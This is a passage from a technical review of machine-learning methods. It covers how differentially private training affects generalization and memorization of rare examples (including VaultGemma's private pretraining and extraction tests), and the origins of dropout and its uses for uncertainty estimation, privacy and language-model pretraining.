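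Ordinary regularization probably explains much of why private training narrows the generalization gap. Clipping and noise restrain training even when the formal guarantee is weak, and Kulynych and colleagues found that stronger weight decay and shorter training also narrowed the gap. The bound must also hold for the algorithm that leaks the most about a single example, but a network trained on more than 160,000 photographs may reveal much less about most of them. *From Privacy to Generalization* (Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia, 2026) still describes the relationship between privacy and generalization in deep networks as an open problem. The paper derives new bounds on how much a private algorithm's output can reveal about its training data. It also uses DP-SGD to learn a prior, a starting distribution over networks, and from this prior obtains informative limits on the error of deep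 networks.

Distributional generalization also describes only the average over many training runs. Kulynych and colleagues describe an artificial algorithm that satisfies it perfectly. Half the time, the algorithm returns a classifier that is right about every training example, and the other half, one that is wrong about all of them. Both classifiers are right about only half of new examples, so the differences between training and test accuracy cancel out on average, but high training accuracy in a single run doesn't indicate high accuracy on new examples. With enough data, differential privacy does imply a stronger version that rules this out, with a bound four times as large. For example, a γ of 0.05 becomes 0.2 and requires at least 800 examples.

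### Making importance sampling work

If a model behaves the same on test data as on training data, engineers can fix a problem on the training data and expect the fix to carry over. Kulynych and colleagues applied this idea to groups with few examples. In the CelebA dataset, the task was to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. Importance sampling draws examples from rare groups more often, so that all groups count equally in training. It often fails with large networks because they can fit every training example whether or not the rare ones appear more often.

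The table shows accuracy for blond men, in per cent, after long training without weight decay or early stopping.

| Training method | Training photographs | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99 | 42 |
| Importance sampling | 100 | 38 |
| DP-SGD | 41 | 29 |
| DP-SGD with importance sampling | 96 | 85 |

DP-SGD alone narrowed the gap from 57 points to 12, but mostly by lowering training accuracy. Test accuracy fell too. Adding importance sampling raised accuracy on both training and test photographs. The test set contains only 180 photographs of blond men, so each of these figures could easily be off by a few points.

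The next table makes a fairer comparison, in which the ordinary methods have their usual regularization. It reports accuracy on the worst group for five datasets. Kulynych and colleagues tuned weight decay and stopping time for the ordinary methods, and noise and stopping time for their own. The "best ordinary" column shows the highest score among several methods for helping rare groups, including two results from an earlier study. The last column covers three methods that add noise to the gradients but do not clip them.

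| Dataset | Importance sampling, ordinary | Best ordinary | Importance sampling, private | Best with noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 82.4 | 89.0 | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 85.8 | 86.5 | 82.5 | 88.5 |
| iNaturalist (species) | 70.6 | 70.6 | 51.4 | 71.0 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 64.3 | 69.9 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 70.4 | 78.0 | 72.3 | 78.0 |

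The private version beat ordinary importance sampling on three datasets, including CelebA, where it scored 86.0% against 82.4%. But it beat the best ordinary method only on CivilComments, by half a point. On CelebA, weighting rare examples more heavily in the loss, with ordinary weight decay, reached 89.0%. Kulynych and colleagues warn against relying on the exact ranking, because some validation groups are very small and validation accuracy differed from test accuracy by up to five points.

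On iNaturalist, private importance sampling lost 19 points. The noise setting there was at most 0.0001, far too little for a meaningful privacy guarantee, so strong privacy cannot explain the loss. The clipping or the smaller batches may have caused it. The team does not report ε for any of the private runs in this comparison, so the gains on the other datasets may also have come with little privacy.

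The noise-only methods did best overall but give no privacy guarantee, because without clipping, a single unusual example can have a gradient too large for any fixed amount of noise to hide. Their success is evidence that gradient noise is a good regularizer, sometimes better than weight decay, but not that privacy improves accuracy.

Gradient noise can also reduce the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Kulynych and colleagues measured a gap of about 30 percentage points between accuracy on attacked training images and on attacked test images. Adding noise to the gradients without clipping them reduced the gap to less than 10 points. A small amount of noise also raised test accuracy under attack to about the level that early stopping achieves, while larger amounts lowered it.

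The benefit is clearer for engineers who need privacy anyway. DP-SGD tends to widen accuracy gaps between groups, and importance sampling can reverse much of this. On CelebA, with ε between 2 and 12, importance sampling reduced the gap between the best and worst groups by 40 to 60 points and lowered average accuracy by about 8 points. On census records, with ε around 0.7, it reduced the gap from 85 points to 25 and lowered overall accuracy from 80.2% to 76.6%.

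Drawing rare examples more often also weakens their privacy, and the privacy guarantee depends on the examples drawn most often. In the census experiment, private importance sampling needed a noise setting five times as high as plain DP-SGD to reach about the same ε. The extra noise is greatest when a group is very small, because its members appear in far more batches than other examples.

### When gradient noise raises accuracy

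A model can have a small gap between training and test accuracy and still be inaccurate on both. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task where private training makes a model more accurate than ordinary training does.

Shi and colleagues trained small two-layer convolutional networks on 1,000 inputs and compared ordinary gradient descent with a version that adds Gaussian noise to every gradient. Each input has two parts of 2,000 numbers each. One part is a fixed pattern, the signal, whose sign gives the label, and the other is random noise that is different for every example. A network can learn the signal, or it can memorize the noise in each training example, which works perfectly on the training data but fails on new data.

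| Average length of the noise, relative to the signal | Ordinary test accuracy | Test accuracy with gradient noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 13 times | 95% | 100% |
| 22 times | 75% | 95% |

This happens because the activation function is nearly flat for small positive inputs and linear above a threshold. A weak signal starts in the flat part, where gradients are tiny, so ordinary training hardly strengthens it. The noise in the examples is larger and crosses the threshold first, so the network fits the training data by memorizing that noise. Adding random noise to the gradients moves the weights around until some units respond to the signal strongly enough to pass the threshold, after which the network learns the signal quickly.

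This differs from the earlier stability argument. In the proof, both methods can reduce the training loss almost to zero, and the gradient noise helps by moving the signal out of the flat region. Another remedy for small gradients, such as a different activation function, might have the same effect. Shi and colleagues did not compare gradient noise with such alternatives or with weight decay.

Their proof holds only under narrow conditions. The signal must be too weak for ordinary training to learn but strong enough for noisy training to learn. Noisy training must stop early to achieve both high accuracy and good privacy. The number of input dimensions must be at least on the order of m⁴n², where m is the number of filters and n is the number of examples. For the experiment's 100 filters and 1,000 examples, that is about 100 trillion dimensions, but the experiment used 2,000. Shi and colleagues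 acknowledge that their experiments use milder settings than the proof, and say that the conditions on the signal are not meant to guide practice.

The level of privacy in the experiments is also uncertain. The training rule has no clipping, so the privacy proof depends on the inputs being roughly the size guaranteed by the artificial data. Real data could contain an outlier that breaks this assumption. The main paper gives no ε for the experiments. Applying its formula to the noisiest dataset gives a guaranteed ε already above 15 after 100 steps. At that level, changing one example could make some outcomes more than three million times as likely without violating the guarantee.

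*Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion about a similar two-layer network. Private training needs a stronger signal than ordinary training, especially at small ε. If ordinary training memorizes the noise in the data, private training does too, and the privately trained model generalizes poorly even when its training loss is very small. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to their choosing a moderate signal strength, where gradient noise can help. Nobody has yet shown how often real datasets fall in that range.

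## What privately trained models fail to learn

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one training example. This does little harm when many other examples carry the same information. But some examples are the only ones of their kind in the dataset, and a model that learns almost nothing from them will make mistakes on similar cases later.

### When accuracy depends on single examples

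Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that the best possible accuracy often requires a model to memorize individual labels. A model memorizes an example's label if it gets the example right after training on it but would probably have got it wrong otherwise.

In this account, each class consists of many subpopulations, as the class "bird" consists of many species in many poses. When their frequencies have a long tail, many subpopulations appear exactly once in the training data. A learner cannot tell from one example whether such a singleton is an oddity that will hardly ever recur or comes from a subpopulation that makes up one in 50,000 images. It therefore has to memorize the useless singletons, including outliers and some mislabelled examples, to benefit from the useful ones.

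Feldman proves that

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (number of singletons the model gets wrong),

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. One worked case has 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ₁ is 0.47/50,000. With ten classes, a model that only guesses the singletons' labels is about 7 percentage points less accurate than the best possible model, whose own error is about 15%.

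A strong privacy guarantee forces a model to do little better than guess on singletons. If the most likely label for a singleton has probability p given the rest of the data, a private model gets the singleton right with probability at most e^ε p + δ. For ten equally likely labels and a negligible δ, this limit is 27% at ε = 1, which lowers accuracy by nearly 6 points in the worked case. For a subpopulation with two examples, the bound uses 2ε instead of ε, and the limit rises to 74%. The limit for singletons reaches 100% at an ε of about 2.3, above which the theorem no longer implies any loss of accuracy.

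*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory on real images. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on random 70% samples of ImageNet and, for each image, compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. About 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3, meaning that training on the image raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size.

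That difference is small, but preventing memorization would probably lower accuracy more, because the networks in this experiment could still memorize the remaining images. More direct evidence is that accuracy on 1,298 of the 50,000 test images depended substantially on one particular training image, usually one that looked very similar. Memorization mattered much less on MNIST, where the digits vary little.

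*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of features. However, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theoretical need for memorization extends to typical datasets. Feldman's argument applies only when a singleton's label is hard to predict from everything else the model has learned. Pretraining on public data may make many such labels easier to predict, and so reduce the accuracy lost to private training.

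### How clipping and noise hide rare examples

DP-SGD can fail to learn rare examples even when its formal privacy guarantee is too weak to require this. Suppose a typical example, which the model already handles fairly well, has a gradient of length 0.5, and a rare example that the model gets wrong has a gradient of length 10. The rare example accounts for 95% of their combined length. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of 1 leaves the typical gradient unchanged but shortens the rare one to 1, reducing its share to 67%.

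The rare example still has a larger gradient than a typical one, but a batch contains many typical examples, and their gradients often point the same way. If 100 of them do, they push the weights by 50 units in that direction. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 hardly affects this push, but it is as large as the rare example's entire contribution. Repetition doesn't solve the problem. In 60 passes through the data, the rare example can push the weights by at most 60 units. With 200 batches per pass, noise is added 12,000 times, and although the noise along the same direction partly cancels, it still typically adds up to about 110 units.

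Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured the effect on MNIST. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500, so that a batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. A network trained without differential privacy was still 97% accurate on 8s and 99% accurate on 2s, which remained common. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, accuracy fell to 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s.

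Clipping and noise lowered accuracy on 8s only in combination. With either one alone, accuracy was 93%, because clipped gradients without noise are small but still point in the right direction, and unclipped gradients are large enough to outweigh the noise. With both, the average gradient for the 8s still had a length of about 110 after 60 passes. The network was therefore still making large errors on 8s, but clipping removed about 99% of each correction and noise obscured the rest. Training for longer didn't close the accuracy gap. Larger batches narrowed it but weakened the privacy guarantee.

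This loss came from the way DP-SGD provides differential privacy. The guarantee itself protects each image separately and would have allowed the network to learn what the 8s had in common. Feldman's theorem can't explain the result, because it concerns subpopulations with one or a few examples, and the network had 500 images of 8s.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar patterns in more realistic tasks. In a gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, private training lowered accuracy more for the darker-skinned group. In a classifier that labeled tweets as positive or negative, accuracy dropped much more for African-American English, which had 1,000 tweets, than for standard American English, which had 60,000. On photographs of plants and animals, with ε = 4.67, the private model nearly matched the ordinary one on large classes but did much worse on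 several small ones. Both models did well on reptiles despite fairly few images, so group size is not the only factor.

They also trained next-word predictors on the posts of 80,000 Reddit users. The private and ordinary models had almost the same overall accuracy, about 18%, but the private models used a smaller vocabulary. They predicted very common words more often, which raised accuracy for users who wrote little else and lowered it for users whose vocabularies had 500 to 1,000 words. This difference didn't show in the overall accuracy because common words account for most correct predictions.

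Feldman's theory also predicts unequal accuracy losses at stronger privacy levels. Suppose two groups each have 5,000 subpopulations, but one group has 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. If memorization were limited as much as it is at an ε of about 1.8, accuracy would fall by 1.5 points for the larger group and 3.5 points for the smaller one. Kulynych and colleagues found that importance sampling can recover some of the accuracy that small groups lose, but it needs more noise for the same privacy.

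### A theory of the loss on atypical images

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses DP-SGD in a two-layer convolutional network. Each input contains a signal and some noise, as in Shi and colleagues' artificial task, but here the noise has a structure that differs between classes, so memorizing it can help the network classify new examples. Long-tailed examples are those an ordinary network recognizes largely by this structure.

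Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the test error for all data and another for long-tailed data. Clipping weakens learning of both the signal and the class-specific structure. The privacy noise raises the limit more for long-tailed data, because one of its terms there grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions (about 32 for their 1,000-dimensional artificial data), and the corresponding term for ordinary data does not. A higher upper limit doesn't prove that the error is higher, so the argument also depends on experiments.

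On artificial data, private networks at ε = 8 were almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strong. When it was weak, ordinary networks could still do well by memorizing the class-specific noise, but private ones could not. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues ranked test images by how much each added to the variation within its class. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on the most and least atypical images, while private networks were clearly worse on the most atypical ones. The ranking only approximates rarity, since an image can add a lot of variation without belonging to a rare subpopulation. Still, the ordinary networks' similar accuracy on both groups suggests that the atypical images were not simply harder.

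### A language model with private pretraining

Language models' training data has an especially long tail, because many facts appear in only a few documents. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, which has one billion parameters and was then the largest open language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. No larger one seems to have appeared since. Sinha's June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, still used VaultGemma to show that differential privacy works at production scale.

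*VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch, on the same 13-trillion-token data mixture as the earlier Gemma 2 models. Each sequence was used about four times on average, so it could push the weights by at most about four times the clipping limit in total. The noise added at each step had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit, which adds up over training to about 190 times the limit in any given direction. By this rough calculation, a fact would have to appear in about 50 sequences for its total push to match the noise. The real number could be higher, because each sequence contains much besides that fact, or lower if related facts make it easier to learn.

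According to Google's announcement, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many.

To check for memorization, the VaultGemma team took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and compared its continuation with the next 50. They found no exact or near matches, whereas all the earlier Gemma models had detectable memorization.

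*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) repeated the test on passages that a model is more likely to memorize. It used 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model with about twice as many parameters, and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm that each passage was in it. But VaultGemma correctly produced the second half of one long, random-looking code, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

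This does not contradict the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. For a passage in five sequences, the effective ε is up to 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. According to the technical report, the training mixture could also contain the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Both memorization results fit the long-tail account, since private training suppressed memorization of text that appeared once much more than of text that appeared often.

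### Does VaultGemma's weak factual recall come from the long tail?

VaultGemma scores well below Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and often close to GPT-2 1.5B, which dates from 2019. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
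| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The long-tail account predicts the large gap on TriviaQA, where guessing scores almost nothing and VaultGemma reaches only 28% of Gemma 3's score. On ARC-Easy, where guessing among four answers scores about 25%, VaultGemma's lead over guessing is 58% of Gemma 3's.

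Other rows are harder to explain as a loss of rare facts alone. VaultGemma keeps only 39% of that lead on HellaSwag, which mostly tests ordinary situations rather than rare facts, and it barely beats guessing on ARC-Challenge. Private training therefore seems to have weakened general ability as well as factual recall. VaultGemma is also better than GPT-2 at trivia and worse at HellaSwag, the opposite of what losing only rare facts would produce. But GPT-2 is a poor control because it was trained on older and different data, and its ARC-Challenge score, which is higher than Gemma 3's, may reflect different test settings.

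Gemma 3 is not a matched control either, because it has a newer design and training recipe. Google trained VaultGemma on Gemma 2's data, with short sequences and very large batches. Google's model card, *vaultgemma-1b*, attributes VaultGemma's lower scores to a trade-off between privacy and usefulness, but these benchmarks cannot show how much of the gap comes from privacy.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles. They split each article into claims and used another language model to check the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture. On AI topics, the figures were 43.2% and 49.4%. Gemma 2's greater size may explain part of these gaps. GPT-2 scored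 39.1% on the science topics, almost the same as VaultGemma, although Wikipedia had no articles on them when GPT-2 was trained.

The best-controlled evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments by Ramesh and colleagues, who trained GPT-J, a model that predates their articles, on the same articles with and without differential privacy. On AI topics, 32.9% of the model's claims were correct before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With private fine-tuning, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so most or all of the gain disappeared. However, the difference between ordinary fine-tuning and ε = 16 was not statistically significant on these topics.

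To test the role of frequency, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 made-up facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass through the data. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts even at 60. Models that started from random weights did worse. These thresholds don't apply to VaultGemma, which learned many facts at ε = 2 because its very large batches made the noise relatively small. But the experiment shows that, with everything else held fixed, private training can keep a model from learning rare facts while it still learns common ones. The missing test is to sort trivia questions by how often their answers appear in VaultGemma's training data and check whether its deficit grows as the answers become rarer.

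A private model that has not learned a fact may state something false instead. Human raters checked articles by the fine-tuned GPT-J models. In the group where the automatic check had found at least half of both models' claims correct, the source text supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims but only 32% of the private model's. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning spreads probability over more possible next words, and suggest that some of it moves from correct answers to wrong ones. Private fine-tuning made no significant difference on topics from the original pretraining data, so it mainly harmed the learning of new facts.

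## Dropout, from a fraud-prevention analogy to a safety tool

Dropout adds randomness to training, as DP-SGD does, but its original link with security is only an analogy to fraud prevention at a bank. Other researchers later used dropout for safety, to estimate when a model might be wrong and to protect training data.

### Three inspirations

In August 2016, Google's AI researchers took questions on Reddit, and one user asked Geoffrey Hinton how he had thought of dropout. Hinton named three "aha moments" in his answer, which is reproduced in a Korean blog post, *제프리 힌튼* (2016).

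Around 2004, Radford Neal suggested to Hinton that the brain might be big because it learns a large collection of models. Hinton thought this would be wasteful, because each model would have to discover the same features again. Then he realized that the models could be different subsets of the same neurons. Soon afterwards, he noticed that the tellers at his bank kept changing. He asked one why, but the teller didn't know. Hinton supposed that employees would have to cooperate to defraud the bank, and that moving them around made this harder. Removing a different random set of neurons for each training example might likewise prevent "conspiracies" and reduce overfitting.

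Hinton's first attempt, which he called sloppy, worked no better than keeping the weights small, and he forgot about it. He returned to the idea in 2011 after a talk in which, as he remembered it, Christos Papadimitriou said that the point of sexual reproduction is to break up complex co-adaptations.

*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) develops the last two analogies. Sexual reproduction splits up sets of genes that work well together, but over time it favours genes that are useful in many combinations. In a network, units are co-adapted when each is useful only alongside particular others, for example because it corrects their mistakes. Co-adapted units can fit the training data but fail on new data.

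The bank story becomes an argument that ten conspiracies of five people would probably cause more havoc than one conspiracy of fifty. If each person plays their part correctly 95% of the time, a conspiracy of fifty succeeds about 8% of the time and a conspiracy of five about 77% of the time. This reverses the original analogy, in which the bank wants every conspiracy to fail, because the designers of a network want small groups of units to succeed.

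Srivastava and colleagues also cite a method that is closer to a real safety technique. Globerson and Roweis (2006) let an adversary choose which inputs to delete, up to a fixed number, and trained the model to minimize its loss under the worst choice. They did not study models with hidden units. Dropout deletes units at random, so it reduces the average loss over deletions instead of the worst-case loss.

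### How dropout works

Each training step goes as follows:

1. For each example in the batch, keep every unit with probability p and switch off the rest. Typical values of p are 0.5 for hidden units and 0.8 for inputs.
2. Compute the prediction and the gradient using only the remaining units.
3. Average the gradients over the batch, counting zero wherever an example did not use a weight, and update the weights.

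A network with n units contains 2ⁿ of these thinned networks, all sharing the same weights. That is too many to average their predictions, so at test time engineers keep every unit on and multiply its outgoing weights by p. Suppose a unit has an output of 2, an outgoing weight of 3 and a p of 0.5. During training, the next unit receives 6 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3. At test time, the weight is halved to 1.5, so the next unit always receives 3. In deep networks, scaling the weights only approximates the average prediction, but on MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues had to sample about 50 thinned networks to match the accuracy of this method.

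In linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the features, the effect of dropout has an exact formula. If dropout deletes features at random, the prediction for one example has mean p Σ xⱼwⱼ and variance p(1 − p) Σ xⱼ²wⱼ². The expected squared error is the squared error of the mean prediction plus this variance. With v = pw for the weights at test time, training therefore minimizes

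‖y − Xv‖² + ((1 − p)/p) Σⱼ sⱼ² vⱼ²,

where X contains the training inputs, y the correct outputs, and sⱼ² is the sum of feature j's squared values. The second term is a weight penalty scaled by the size of each feature. If one feature's values are ten times as large as another's, the same weight costs 100 times as much.

This penalty discourages co-adaptation. Suppose two features are nearly identical, with s² = 1 for both and p = 0.5. Weights of 10 and −9 give almost the same predictions as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but their penalty is 181 instead of 0.5. The large weights mostly cancel each other, so the predictions will have large errors if the two features differ a little more in new data. In this simple case, an ordinary weight penalty of the right form would have the same effect without randomness. Srivastava and colleagues knew of no equivalent formula for deep networks.

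### The original results

On MNIST, a network with dropout had a test error of 1.35%, compared with 1.60% for a smaller network without dropout in a 2003 study, so other differences may have contributed to the improvement. In a fairer comparison, Srivastava and colleagues trained one architecture with several regularizers and tuned each one. The error was 1.62% with weight decay and 1.35% with a limit on the size of each unit's incoming weights. Adding dropout reduced these errors to 1.25% and 1.05%.

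Dropout also reduced the error on CIFAR-100 from 43.48% to 37.20%, and on a large collection of news articles from 31.05% to 29.62%. Training with dropout typically took two to three times as long. With only 100 or 500 MNIST images, dropout did not help, because the network could memorize them despite the noise. With more images the benefit grew, then shrank as overfitting became less of a problem.

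To look for co-adaptation, Srivastava and colleagues trained two small networks to reconstruct MNIST digits, one with dropout and one without. Both reconstructed new digits about equally well. Without dropout, individual units did not seem to detect anything meaningful, but with dropout they detected edges, strokes and spots. Dropout also made the activations sparser, which they call a side effect. Few units were highly active for any given image, and the average activation fell from about 2.0 to 0.7. The evidence on co-adaptation is weaker than the accuracy results because it relies on people looking at the features of two small networks.

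### Dropout as a measure of uncertainty

A classifier can assign a probability close to 1 to an answer even when the input is unlike anything in its training data. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed a way to detect such cases, now called Monte Carlo dropout. It leaves dropout on at test time and runs the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time. The average output is the prediction, and the spread of the outputs indicates the uncertainty. A system that reads postcodes, for example, could pass uncertain cases to a person. Networks already trained with dropout can use the method without retraining.

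The theoretical argument is Bayesian. A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to many possible functions, given the data, and a Gaussian process is a standard example. Gal and Ghahramani show that training with dropout and weight decay approximately fits a deep Gaussian process. The randomly thinned networks serve as samples of possible functions.

They tested the method on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the training data, an ordinary network predicted a nonsensical value with high confidence. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was still nonsensical but came with high uncertainty. The amount of uncertainty seems to have depended on the activation function. In the plot for one network, they drew the uncertainty band at eight standard deviations instead of the usual two to make it easier to see.

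The linear model shows why this measure can mislead. The variance of its output is p(1 − p) Σ xⱼ²wⱼ², which depends on the input's size, the weights and the chosen p. As training data accumulate, the weights settle at fixed values, so the variance does not shrink to zero. It also does not depend directly on whether the training data included similar inputs.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found a similar problem in small neural networks. They fitted curves to between 15 and 150 points, with a gap in the middle of the data. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network both became more uncertain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but with Monte Carlo dropout the uncertainty stayed roughly constant. Combining several networks trained from different random starting points gave a more realistic pattern,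 and this worked even better without dropout, so the improvement came from using several networks. The tasks were simple and artificial, and Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting Monte Carlo dropout altogether would need more experiments.

Earlier work had raised related objections. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) cites evidence that engineers have to calibrate the method's settings to get good estimates. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical AI safety methods, describes Monte Carlo dropout as widely used but warns of confident errors and notes that ensembles of separately trained networks give more diverse estimates. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that ensembles are also better calibrated, largely because Monte Carlo dropout depends so heavily on the dropout rate, the share of units switched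 off.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still lists Monte Carlo dropout as one of the more scalable approximations to Bayesian methods. However, Gal and Ghahramani's argument applies only to networks trained with dropout, and many large language models are trained without it.

### Privacy and stability

Dropout's randomness can also hide individual records, which is the purpose of differential privacy. *To Drop or Not to Drop* (Jain, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2015) proves this for some simple models. In its simplest example, each person answers yes or no to many questions, and the algorithm must find the question with the fewest yeses. Dropout erases each answer with probability one half before the count.

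If 10,000 people said yes to a question, about 5,000 of these answers remain, with a standard deviation of 50. One person can change the count by at most 1, which is hard to detect amid this random variation. Even for a count of 5,100, two standard deviations above the average, one person's answer changes the probability of getting that count by at most about 4%.

The protection fails for rare answers. If nobody said yes, the count is always 0 because there is nothing to erase. If one person changes their answer to yes, the count becomes 1 half the time, which can affect the result and reveal that person's answer. Jain and colleagues therefore add a test and give no result if any question has too few yeses. DP-SGD avoids this problem because its noise does not shrink when a feature is rare, but the same noise can prevent a model from learning rare features at all.

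Jain and colleagues extend the proof to generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, under certain conditions on the data. The proof does not cover deep networks, for which they offer only stability experiments, which measure how much test error changes when part of the training data is missing.

On a set of newsgroup posts, logistic regression was more stable with dropout than with weight decay, and almost 3% more accurate. When the team removed the examples closest to the decision boundary, the advantage disappeared once more than half of the data was gone. A deep network trained on MNIST was also more stable with dropout, but the comparison was with a network that had no regularization. Stable accuracy is also much weaker than privacy, because a model's test error can stay the same while the model memorizes someone's record.

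### Language models and repeated data

Dropout has become less common in language models. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, note that the original dropout rate was 0.5, that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used 0.1, and that the LLaMA paper does not report any dropout. Large language models often go through their training data only once. Every batch is then new, so dropout has little overfitting to prevent but still slows learning.

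Liu and colleagues trained BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, in a single pass over the data with different amounts of dropout. The models without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it.

The versions of BERT trained without dropout were also easier to correct with MEND, a method that changes a stored fact by adjusting the weights. Dropout made no difference with a second editing method. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, so changing one copy is not enough. If so, the redundancy that protects a model when it loses units could also make its errors harder to fix.

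Dropout is more useful when engineers repeat data, which is becoming common as they run out of new text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary language models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many subnetworks (experts) for each token. Without regularization, the mixture-of-experts models were better than ordinary models on new data but worse once the data repeated 32 times. A high dropout rate hurt performance when there was little repetition but greatly reduced the damage when there was a lot. With strong regularization of this kind, mixture-of-experts models stayed ahead even at 64 repetitions. No method fully matched training on the same amount of new text.

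Jha and colleagues also measured how much the loss rose when they disabled a single expert. In models with 128 experts, the increase was 2.3 times as large after 32 repetitions as with no repetition. Dropout made models less dependent on any single expert at every level of repetition. This fits Hinton's original idea quite well, although it does not prove that the reduced dependence prevented overfitting.

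Strong weight decay may provide much of the same benefit as dropout. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens, repeated 120 times. Its average score on six benchmarks was 46.83% with the usual weight decay of 0.1, 49.95% with a weight decay of 0.5, and 51.30% with a weight decay of 0.1 and a dropout rate of 0.1. Nearly three quarters of dropout's lead over the stronger weight decay comes from one benchmark, LAMBADA. Results were still improving at 0.5, the strongest weight decay they tried, so the comparison may favour dropout.

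Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a large benefit from weight decay. For a model with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens of unique text, strong weight decay, tuned together with other settings, reduced the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. They then added a training objective on text with randomly hidden tokens, which is similar to applying dropout to the input. This lowered the loss by another 0.006 to 0.03, depending on model size. By contrast, Jha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from weight decay, but they tested values only up to 0.4.

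### Dropout as a control

Dropout was never a safety method, so its success is not evidence that making models safer improves learning. The bank story does not change this, because Hinton's first attempt after visiting the bank failed, and an analogy from biology led him to try again.

Dropout is more useful as a matched control for safety techniques, because it reduces overfitting but does not make models resistant to attacks and has no proven privacy benefit in deep networks. For example, virtual adversarial training improved on a CIFAR-10 baseline that already used dropout, so its gain was additional to dropout's.

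## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: broader competence, narrower outputs

Unlike dropout, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as safety research, and within five years it had become the usual way to turn a language model into an assistant. It also tends to make a model's answers more alike and more agreeable. Some of these drawbacks come from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning in general and would appear even without human feedback.

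### From backflips to chat assistants

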